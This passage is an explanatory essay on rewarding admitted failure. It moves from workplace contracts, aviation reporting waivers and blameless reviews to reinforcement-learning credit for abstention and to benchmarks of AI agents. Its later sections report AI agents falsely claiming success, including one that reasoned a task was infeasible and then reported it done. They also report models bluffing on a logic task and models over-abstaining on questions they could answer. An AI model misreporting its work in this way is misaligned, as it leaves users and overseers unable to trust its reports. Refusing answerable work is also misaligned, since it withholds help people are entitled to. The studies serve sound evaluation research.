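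An employee whose job depends on the first result may prefer not to try anything new. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) derived the contract that best encourages trying new approaches when the employee can also shirk. Under this contract, the employer tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who does the reverse. The employer also has to commit to the plan for the long term and give timely feedback.

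Manso finds that ordinary performance pay works better for repeating a known method. A nurse measuring a standard dose isn't exploring anything, so Manso's argument gives no reason to tolerate dosing errors. The case for forgiving her report depends instead on how hard the error is to detect and how valuable the warning is.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the contract in a Harvard laboratory with 379 participants. Each ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, the price, and the lemonade's color, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so anyone who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

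In the main comparison, 51 people received a fixed wage, 46 received half their profits throughout, and 47 received half their profits from the last ten periods only.

| | Fixed wage | Half of all profits | Half of profits from the last ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices outside the business district in the first ten periods | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Ended at the school | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Average profit per period (francs, the game's currency) | 102 | 96 | 111 |
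| Seconds spent on each decision | 24 | 30 | 31 |

The people in the last column spent more time on their decisions than the fixed-wage group, even in the ten periods when their earnings didn't count, presumably because what they learned would pay later. They were also more likely to keep careful records of their choices and profits (82 percent, against 55 percent on the fixed wage). The fixed-wage group wasn't penalized for failure either, but it was never rewarded for success, which puts it closer to the comfort zone of Edmondson's chart.

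Participants may have taken the contract as a hint that exploring would be profitable. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and assigned each person one by die roll. Of those assigned the contract that shared profits from only the last ten periods, 69 percent still ended at the school.

The researchers gave two more groups the contract for the last ten periods, but told them that the experiment would end early for anyone who earned less than 800 francs in the first ten. Under this threat, people chose a location outside the business district 47 percent of the time. When the researchers also promised 250 francs to anyone they dismissed, the figure was 59 percent. Among those who weren't dismissed, 45 percent finished at the school under the plain threat and 65 percent with the payment. This second difference is less certain, because it was no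 longer significant when Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after ten periods, including those they were about to dismiss.

The experiment is good evidence that an employer can forgive early failure without losing effort, provided that later success pays. It isn't evidence about candor, because the computer recorded every profit and participants couldn't hide a failure. A bad recipe also cost them a few dollars at most.

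### Slips, risky habits and recklessness

Hospitals and airlines often use an approach called just culture, in which the response to an error depends on the kind of conduct behind it. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial has made a slip. Her manager consoles her and looks for the cause. A nurse who has stopped scanning barcodes because the scanner is slow and nothing has gone wrong so far has a risky habit. Her manager coaches her and tries to get a faster scanner. A nurse who comes to work drunk is reckless, since she knows the danger and ignores it, and her manager disciplines her.

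In principle, the response doesn't depend on whether the patient was harmed, because harm is partly luck. A manager who consoles a nurse after a harmless slip should also console her when the same slip makes a patient ill.

Kaplow and Shavell's model helps explain the distinction. The threat of a fine can persuade a worker to leave a guard on a machine, but nobody decides to misread a label. A fine for misreading labels can only make people somewhat more careful, and it discourages them from reporting their mistakes. Recklessness is a choice, so a penalty can deter it more effectively. But a reckless employee gets no lighter penalty for confessing and will probably say nothing, so the hospital depends on audits and colleagues to find out.

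The safety scholar Sidney Dekker objects that who draws the line matters more than where it runs. A skipped scan may look like a harmless habit to nurses who all skip it, and like recklessness to a hospital facing a lawsuit. People also tend to think a risk was more obvious once they know it ended badly. A manager who understaffed the ward has an interest in judging the nurse reckless.

A hospital can reduce this problem without abandoning the categories. It could ask a panel that includes other nurses to classify the conduct, tell the panel what the nurse did before telling it what happened to the patient, and let her appeal. But the hospital still appoints the panel, and a nurse who skipped a scan has to predict how strangers will classify it. She may decide not to report it.

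### The American aviation waiver

The United States has had a written rule for forgiving aviation errors for about 50 years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation weren't sharing information. Pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else reads them.

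The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which the FAA lists as active. A pilot who broke a rule, for example by flying at the wrong altitude, escapes a civil penalty or a suspended license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime, no accident, and no action by the FAA that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
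- The FAA has not found in an earlier enforcement action that the pilot committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

Even if the FAA waives the pilot's penalty, it can still formally find that he broke the rule. Because of that finding, he presumably could not rely on a second waiver for the next five years.

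NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the pilot's name and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. The FAA therefore doesn't learn of the violation from the report. If the FAA finds out another way, such as from radar, it will pursue the case, and the pilot can then produce the receipt. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached, so it warns people not to send them. NASA bars its analysts from holding jobs with the FAA or an airline.

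The program partly addresses Dekker's objection by keeping the reports away from the agency that punishes people. But the FAA still interprets the conditions. Rotor & Wing International, a helicopter trade magazine, calls it potentially "daunting" to determine whether an act was both inadvertent and not deliberate. A federal appeals court had to interpret the phrase in *Ferguson v. NTSB* in 1982.

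The exclusion for lack of competence may give the FAA even more discretion. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* is mainly about a different program, in which companies disclose violations directly to the FAA. It calls the question of qualification the agency's "ace in the hole", a convenient way to avoid forgiving anyone, and notes that the NASA program has the same exclusion. But the danger is greater for the companies because, unlike pilots who report to NASA, they have confessed to the FAA.

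Some airlines also take part in the Aviation Safety Action Program, a separate program for employees' reports that follows the same principle. According to a law firm's article in Corporate Compliance Insights, employers in the program can generally still investigate and discipline an employee for a reported mistake, unless the report is the employer's only source.

### Blameless reviews and a reliability target

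Many software companies review every serious outage without blaming anyone. The engineers write down what each person did and knew at the time, then try to work out why a reasonable person would have done it. They record the fixes and decide who will make them.

The same companies often set a target for the percentage of time a service must work. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Engineers call this allowance an error budget.

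Suppose an engineer types a command into the live database, thinking she is in the test copy, and the service goes down. She tells her colleagues immediately, and they restore it in 35 minutes. In the review, the team finds that the two windows look identical, so it gives the live one a red border and requires a second person to approve dangerous commands. Nobody reprimands her. But the service has only 8 minutes of allowed downtime left for the month, and the team has agreed to postpone new features whenever that allowance runs low. The sales staff will have to wait for the feature they wanted while the engineers work on reliability.

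The team has forgiven the engineer and kept the standard. If customers need better service, the company can raise the uptime target to 99.99 percent, which allows about 4 minutes of downtime a month, and still not blame anyone.

The arrangement works best when the company measures downtime automatically. A program outside the company's network can try the service every minute, so engineers can't improve the downtime figure by keeping quiet about mistakes. This also eases Levitt and Snyder's problem, because a manager can send help or change the plan after a warning and still see how reliable the service was.

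The target is a much weaker measure of any one engineer's work. Someone who repeatedly skips required tests could hide behind blameless reviews while the rest of the team keeps the service running. Her manager needs to catch and address the skipped tests through ordinary supervision. Conversely, teammates who lose a month of feature work may be angry with the person whose command caused the outage. Even if nobody blames that person in the review, teammates may do so outside it, and the next engineer may be slower to speak up.

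### Do the rules raise reporting and preserve performance?

According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, pilots often file a report to get the waiver. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* explains that the program waives certain penalties to ensure that it receives the information. The waiver therefore probably increases reporting, but we can't tell by how much from pilots' motives alone.

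The waiver probably does least to encourage reports of the errors that are hardest to detect. A pilot has a good reason to send in the form if a controller saw him stray from his altitude. If nobody could have noticed the mistake, he gains almost nothing from a waiver, because he was unlikely to be penalized anyway. He will then report it only if he cares about preventing the next one, or if pilots at his airline routinely file reports.

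Even a large rise in reports wouldn't show that pilots were flying as carefully as before, for the same reason that a ward's error count doesn't show how safe the ward is. Ederer and Manso measured performance, but nobody in their experiment had to admit a failure.

Airlines could measure reporting and performance separately, because flight recorders log a plane's altitude whether or not the crew reports a mistake. Suppose an airline's recorders show 200 altitude errors in the year before it introduces a waiver, and crews reported 50 of them. The following year the recorders show 190, of which crews reported 133. The share reported has risen from 25 to 70 percent, and the crews are flying about as well as before. If the recorders had shown 300 errors instead, the airline would have to consider whether the waiver had made its crews careless, however many they had reported.

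## What does an AI model learn when admitting failure earns credit?

The aviation waiver reduces the penalty a pilot faces for reporting honestly. A developer can do something similar for a language model by giving it partial credit for admitting failure. The amount of credit determines which attempts are worth making.

### When answering pays

If a model can only answer a question or abstain, a grader might give it 1 point for a right answer, *a* points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average by answering and *a* by abstaining, so it should answer when *p* > *a*. With a credit of 0.75, it should answer if it has an 80 percent chance of being right, but abstain if it has a 60 percent chance. With no credit, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

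Researchers more often give abstention 0 and subtract a penalty, λ, for a wrong answer. Answering then scores *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is above 0 when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

The two scales create the same incentive when λ = *a* / (1 − *a*). Subtracting *a* from every score on the first scale and dividing by 1 − *a* gives the second scale. A right answer still scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*a* / (1 − *a*). Neither step changes which choice is better. The last column of this table gives the average score, on the penalty scale, for answering a question with an 80 percent chance of success.

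| Credit *a* | Matching penalty λ | Answer when *p* exceeds | Score for answering at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | −1.00 |

C. K. Chow published this threshold in 1970, for recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Adam Kalai and colleagues applied it to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). According to Che, Yuan and colleagues in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Kalai's group argues that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards models for guessing confidently, and recommends penalizing errors, giving abstention zero or partial credit, and stating the stakes. An announced penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75 percent confident.

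### When trying costs something

An AI agent can also attempt a task, notice that the attempt failed and admit it. Suppose trying costs *c* points. The agent then earns 1 with probability *p* and *a* otherwise, so trying is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *c* on average. Quitting at once is worth *a*. Trying pays when

*p*(1 − *a*) > *c*

A success earns 1 − *a* more than an admission. For a task with *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, a credit of 0.1 makes *p*(1 − *a*) equal to 0.27, which is more than *c*, so the agent should try. A credit of 0.5 lowers it to 0.15, which is less than *c*, so the agent should quit. The better choice changes from trying to quitting when the credit passes one third.

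If trying carries no penalty, any chance of success justifies an attempt, as long as admitting failure earns less than the 1 point for success. If trying carries a penalty of 0.2 and an admission earns 0.8, no task is worth attempting, because even certain success earns only 0.2 more than an admission, and the penalty cancels that gain.

Developers who penalize long responses often do so to save computing time. Some subtract points for length, and others set a limit and penalize any response that exceeds it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, scored a response of more than 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at minus half the error penalty, which is −5 when λ = 10. If one attempt in ten exceeded the limit, attempts would lose half a point on average, which a quick "I don't know" would avoid.

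These penalties for effort may not match how much effort the user wants. A user who would happily wait another hour for a working program loses out when the agent quits early, even though quitting maximized the agent's score in training.

### Why training can miss the best policy

The thresholds apply to a model that can estimate its chance of success on each question and act on the estimate. Reinforcement learning is cruder. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same question, often eight. The training software compares each attempt's score with the group's average and makes the above-average attempts more probable. If every attempt is an abstention, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the group.

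The model also uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can change its response to another. Suppose half the training questions are easy for the model (*p* = 0.95), half are hard (*p* = 0.4), and the penalty is 3.

| Policy | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.80 | −1.40 | −0.30 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
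| Answer only easy questions | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |

The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. But if the model doesn't yet distinguish well between them, training on the hard questions increases abstention on all questions more than training on the easy ones reduces it. Once the model abstains on almost every question, it rarely produces the right answers to easy questions that would reverse the trend.

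A model that keeps attempting problems may also get better at them, until it succeeds often enough for attempts to be worthwhile despite a penalty that was too harsh at the start.

### Six runs on grade-school math

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems. Before training, 70.1 percent of its answers were right. An average answer therefore breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34, which they treat as the critical value. They trained the model six times for 100 steps each, at four penalties, and tested it on 500 problems held out from training.

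| Penalty | Multiple of the critical value | Answer when *p* exceeds | Runs | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more in both |

The untrained model abstained on 2 percent of problems. At the highest penalty, both trained models abstained on every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts, although the chance of success on most of those problems was presumably well above the 90 percent threshold. Below the critical penalty, the models still answered most of the problems on which their chance of success was too low. Average accuracy at the start predicted these outcomes better than the threshold for each problem did.

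The run at 1.25 times the critical value kept answering 94 percent of the problems, although by that reasoning it should have collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this as a race in which the penalty makes answers rarer while practice makes them more accurate. In this run, accuracy passed the required 75 percent within 40 steps, while answers were still common. At the highest penalty, accuracy needed to reach 90 percent but reached only 80 percent in one run and 77 percent in the other before the answers died out.

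Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from practice rather than from skipping hard problems, because accuracy rose to 79 percent in both runs at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing. There was only one run at 1.25 times the critical value, and another might have ended differently.

A logic task in the same study gives stronger evidence for the race, although the danger there was bluffing. The model could claim without proof that a statement followed from some rules, which always earned a fixed reward, or it could say that the statement didn't follow and give a justification, which a program checked. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave rewards equally often at the start but ignored whether the justification was valid. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the unproved claim initially earned more. All nine lottery runs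 ended in bluffing. Five of the nine checked runs also slid toward bluffing, giving the honest verdict less than half the time at their lowest point, but recovered to 68 to 85 percent by the end. Getting better at justification seems to have rescued those five, because only the checker rewarded it. The study didn't include a lottery control for abstention.

They also trained two code models to judge whether a program contained a bug. Answering "correct" earned 0.3 points whether or not it was true, while "buggy" earned points only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. When the reward for this evidence was slightly below the break-even amount, the models ended up identifying 0 and 3 percent of the buggy programs. When it was three times the break-even amount, they identified 93 and 87 percent, but they also called about half of the correct programs buggy. Each model was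 trained only once in each setting. Too large a reward for reporting faults can evidently produce false reports, much as too much credit for abstaining produces false claims of ignorance.

### A collapse that looks like progress

Developers usually add a penalty during training for drifting away from the original model. Che and colleagues proved that a model can still stop answering questions despite this penalty, even if the original model answered nearly everything.

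Let *q* be the probability that the model answers rather than abstains. The scores change the model's tendency to answer in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at *q* = 0.0001. The usual anchor, which pulls the model back toward its original behavior, contains the same factor. Both effects therefore fade as the model gets close to always abstaining, and it gets stuck there.

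In their mathematical model, the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on a limited internal signal that all the questions share.
- Abstaining is something the model can do during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse. A developer watching the average score would see nothing wrong, because the score rises toward zero as the model stops answering. In the example with easy and hard questions, it would rise from −0.30 to 0.

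Che and colleagues tested this on short factual questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times. On 500 held-out questions of the kind the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge.

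The researchers repeated each run without the score signal from the hard questions, leaving everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000 every time. This control is the best evidence that the signal from the hard questions stopped the model from answering the easy ones.

They also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B once. Within ten steps it collapsed and almost stopped answering, and it stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again. By the end its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still declined many questions. A collapse can therefore be temporary, but few developers would keep training through thousands of unproductive steps to see whether the model recovers.

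In all these runs, the model had to answer or refuse with its first token. Che and colleagues haven't tested refusals that a model phrases freely or reaches after some reasoning. They acknowledge that other teams have trained models with a penalty of 1 and reduced false answers without runaway refusal. They suggest that those teams' questions may have been easy enough for a model to gain points by answering everything.

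### A penalty that disappears

Some versions of GRPO can also change the effect of the penalty that the developer chose, because they subtract the group's average score and then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the wrong answer scores 2.625 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.99. With a penalty of 9, those figures are 7.875 and 2.98. The wrong answer's adjusted score is −2.65 in both cases. If that one answer were right instead, its adjusted score would be +2.65.

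When a model rarely answers, a wrong answer discourages answering as much as a right one encourages it, whatever the penalty for being wrong. Training then encourages the model to answer any question it has more than an even chance of getting right. A developer who set a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only when 90 percent confident could get one that answers when 60 percent confident.

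The collapses on math problems and factual questions have another cause, since neither team divided by the standard deviation in those runs.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *r* between 0 and 1. After training, the developer picks a threshold, and the system replaces any answer with confidence below it with "I don't know".

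A confidence report of *r* earns 1 − (*y* − *r*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is a form of the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the model's answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.95 earns 0.73 and reporting 0.3 earns 0.63. An accurate report earns the most on average, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

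On its own, this score can reward a model for failing. A model with a 40 percent chance of being right earns 0.76 on average for reporting 0.4, but it would earn a perfect 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for being right and show that it must weigh more than the confidence score. With a weight of 2, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.8 + 0.76 = 1.56, while deliberate failure still earns 1.

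In three runs with the 1.5B model, the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47 percent to between 78 and 81 percent. Accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent, and the average squared gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7B model reached 94 percent accuracy, and its confidence cleared the threshold on 98 percent of questions.

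The researchers used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal activity. It is unknown whether training would work as well on confidence that a model states in words. The proposal also relies on the model producing an answer to every question, which takes little computation for trivia but could take a lot for a week-long programming task.

### Telling a model about penalties and training it on them

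A model can also fail by hardly ever abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and let them answer "I don't know". The penalties ranged from 1 to 100, and the questions came from GSM8K, a medical exam and a set of graduate-level science problems. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90 percent of the time averages −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

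Overconfidence may explain some of this. A model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 99.5 percent follows the rule by answering. But raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the confidence needed to answer from 50 to 99 percent, and models abstained about as often as before. For overconfidence to explain that fully, they would have to be nearly certain about almost everything. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that models sometimes reasoned about their uncertainty and then answered anyway. Newer models may respond better to a stated penalty.

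This doesn't conflict with the collapses, because these models only read about the penalty, whereas the small models were trained with it. Abstention changed a great deal when Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with the penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B at six penalties on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Penalty in training | Behavior on the puzzles |
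|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never abstained, about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 and 5 | Abstained on 5–10% of easy and 60–95% of hard puzzles, under 2% wrong |
| 10 | Abstained on most hard puzzles, under 1% wrong |
| 20 | Abstained on everything |

At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on 10 percent by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning where abstaining earns more reward than answering. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that answering and abstaining may have competed during training, with answering narrowly prevailing at a penalty of 10 and abstaining prevailing at 20. Both explanations could be true, since the model at a penalty of 10 still abstained on the hard puzzles.

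Many of the abstentions were on puzzles the model could solve. The model trained at a penalty of 1 solved 77.5 percent of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5 percent. When the researchers asked again after each abstention, up to 64 times in all, it solved 92.5 percent and abstained on 0.5 percent, while wrong answers rose from 3 to 7 percent. By the user's standard, it had been giving up too early, at least if repeated attempts took little time and compute.

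On harder competition problems, from a dataset called MATH, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B. Its results make it possible to work out how much each model would score per 100 problems under different penalties:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points if errors cost 1 | Points if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 11 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88 | 6 | 6 | 81 | 25 |
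| 10 | 63 | 3 | 34 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced the right ones by about one per hundred problems. With a penalty of 10, the model gave 26 fewer right answers and about 9 fewer wrong ones. That trade is wasteful for homework but may be sensible if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The researchers also trained a single model with randomly varying penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points among the models trained separately. Stating the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, may therefore have little effect on abstention with current methods, even when the scoring in training matches the stated penalty.

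### An adjustable credit, within limits

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the credit for abstaining in finer steps. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention somewhere in between. The table converts their scores to the credit *a* and shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

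| Credit *a* | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

As the credit for abstaining rose, Qwen abstained gradually more often, while Granite's abstentions increased more abruptly. The difference fits the critical value from the math runs. When offered the option to abstain before training, Granite was right on 48 percent of the questions it answered, so a credit of 0.5 exceeded what its average answer earned. Qwen was right on 71 percent, and none of the credits were that high. The absence of abstentions at a credit of 0.25 also makes sense, because a blind guess among the four options was right a quarter of the time.

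The evidence is thin because the models faced only about 100 test questions, which gives a percentage near 50 a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and Jha and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Qwen's jump from 16 to 41 percent abstention is too large to be noise, but its drop from 61 to 60 percent correct answers is well within the margin of error.

Credit also has no effect on a behavior that never occurs. Before training, Granite abstained on open-ended math problems 0.03 percent of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight attempts contained an abstention to reward. After training with a credit of 0.375, it abstained on none of the test problems. Jha and colleagues then tried training it first on medical questions in which they had replaced a random 30 percent of the answers with "I don't know". After that, even a credit of 0.25 on the math problems produced 39 percent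 abstention, with 35 percent right answers. The untrained model had got 46 percent right, so learning to abstain on random questions may have led it to decline some problems it could have solved.

### From one answer to a long task

These experiments show that a modest change in the credit for admitting failure can move a small model from answering almost everything to answering nothing, even when it still has the ability to answer. They also show that training needs examples of both attempts and admissions to compare. Both problems could affect agents on long tasks, especially when success is rare. If an agent initially succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. In those groups, an admission gets the top score, however small the credit.

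But answering a question leaves out part of the decision an agent faces. A model answering trivia gets no test result before it commits, whereas a coding agent can run its program and see it crash. Let *h* be the share of failed attempts that an agent notices and admits, with the rest earning 0. Trying is then worth

*p* + (1 − *p*)*ha* − *c*

With *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.05, an agent that notices none of its failures earns 0.25 by trying and 0.5 by quitting. An agent that notices all of them earns 0.60 by trying. Trying earns more than quitting once the agent notices more than about 71 percent of its failures. A credit that makes a model stop answering trivia questions might therefore do no harm to an agent that checks its work well.

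The questions also all had answers a program could check, while a long task may be impossible or succeed only in part. Bottman and Oblomkov say that nobody has tested their threshold on larger models or open-ended tasks. Before applying it to agents, developers would have to measure how often an agent notices its own failures and how much effort its attempts take, and a trivia quiz can't provide either number.

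## Do AI agents give up too easily or too rarely?

An AI agent gives up too easily when it stops on a task it could have completed with reasonable effort. It gives up too rarely when it keeps working on an infeasible task, or reports having completed one. In 2026 tests, agents often pursued infeasible tasks. They seem to abandon feasible tasks much less often, but few researchers have measured how often this happens.

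### Four outcomes to count

Suppose a user asks an agent to email last month's invoice to a customer. If the invoice is in the user's files, the agent can attempt the task or give up. If nobody wrote the invoice, the agent can refuse and explain why, or it can continue anyway, perhaps by sending an older invoice and reporting success.

| | Agent goes ahead | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible task | Attempted | Abandoned |
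| Infeasible task | Pursued or falsely reported as done | Refused |

An agent's rate of wrongly stopping is the share of feasible tasks it abandons, and its rate of wrongly continuing is the share of infeasible tasks it pursues. The two rates are measured on different tasks, so neither can be calculated from the other.

A test made only of infeasible tasks can't show whether an agent gives up on feasible ones. An agent that answers every request with "This can't be done" would make no mistakes on 100 infeasible tasks, so it would score higher than an agent that refuses 80 of them but would do useful work on feasible tasks. Adding 100 feasible tasks would reveal the first agent's flaw, because it would abandon them all.

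Researchers also need to look at how attempts end. An agent that fails at a feasible task can admit the failure or claim success. An agent that runs out of steps hasn't given up, because it didn't choose to stop.

### Nine models with missing tools

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made feasible tasks infeasible by taking tools away. They had three models attempt 2,327 tasks from four existing test sets. When all three completed a task, the researchers removed the tools that all three had used. For example, if all three models used the payment tool to pay a bill, the task is probably infeasible without it.

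This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them and judged 94.7 percent to be truly infeasible. In just over half of the exceptions, another tool could have worked, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. An agent that stopped on one of these gave up on a feasible task, but its refusal was scored as correct.

The researchers then told nine models to check for the necessary tools before starting and, if a task was infeasible, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The table shows how often each model wrongly continued and how many tokens it used on average.

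| Model | Wrongly continued | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
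| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Continuing used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as stopping. Part of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, since models may detect a missing tool more easily in short tasks.

Not every wrong continuation was a bluff. The researchers counted a model as stopping only if it wrote "STOP" or a similar statement, so a model that suggested outside services to the user might have been counted as continuing. Some models may also have answered correctly from memory. In 91 of the 100 cases the researchers examined, the model gave a final answer without using any of the required tools.

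It's unclear how many of those answers were right. Cheng and colleagues list the number of infeasible tasks that each model completed correctly, but for all nine models this equals its total number of wrong continuations (223 for GPT-5.5, for instance). If both counts were right, no model would have continued and failed, yet the researchers report what such failures cost, so the list is probably mislabeled.

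The results don't show how often the models wrongly gave up. On average, the models completed between 50 and 60 percent of the original, feasible tasks, but the rest could include tasks they abandoned as well as tasks they tried and failed.

This gap matters most for their most striking result. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8 percent of infeasible tasks. When it planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the rate fell to 2.6 percent. The researchers think planning exposes missing tools early, which is plausible. But they tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so the planner may instead have become more likely to refuse any task.

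### A desktop agent that never admitted failure

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary desktop programs such as spreadsheets and image editors. Of these tasks, 27 were infeasible. The agent used one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, in three roles. A gate inspected the computer and decided whether the task was feasible, a planner set milestones, and an executor did the work with a mouse, a keyboard and code.

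| | Agent went ahead | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 334 feasible tasks | 270 solved, 64 failed | 0 |
| 27 infeasible tasks | 7, all falsely reported as done | 20 refused |

The gate refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and no feasible ones. Because none of the 334 tasks was falsely refused, the true rate of false refusals on similar tasks is probably below 1 percent. On average, a correct refusal cost less than a cent, while an infeasible task that got past the gate cost 37 cents and took 31 steps.

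The agent made most of its false completion claims on feasible tasks. Of the 64 failed attempts at feasible tasks, 57 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent made 64 false claims overall, and a test with only infeasible tasks would have exposed just seven of them.

The executor had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Conflicting instructions may explain much of this. The executor was told in one passage to use the command as soon as it thought a task was infeasible, and in another that the gate had already decided whether the task was feasible and not to second-guess that decision. In four of the seven missed cases, the executor correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the task was infeasible, then reported success anyway.

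The same instructions reserved the command for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection. An executor that had failed to format a document had no obvious way to report that. This doesn't excuse the claims of success, since it could have kept working until its steps ran out, but a clearer command might have led some executors to admit failure.

Kumar and colleagues gave a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same 361 tasks and 100-step limit. It solved 113, falsely claimed success on 118 and declared failure on 142. The researchers conclude that greater capability made the agent unwilling to report trouble.

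The reported counts suggest another explanation. The weaker agent ended 214 runs by claiming completion, and the remaining 147 runs match the number that reached the step limit. Most of its 142 declarations of failure therefore probably came when it had no steps left. If so, the weaker agent was not giving up early, and its admissions may be weak evidence of its willingness to report trouble. The two agents also ran on different software, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of software.

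### The cost of stopping a run early

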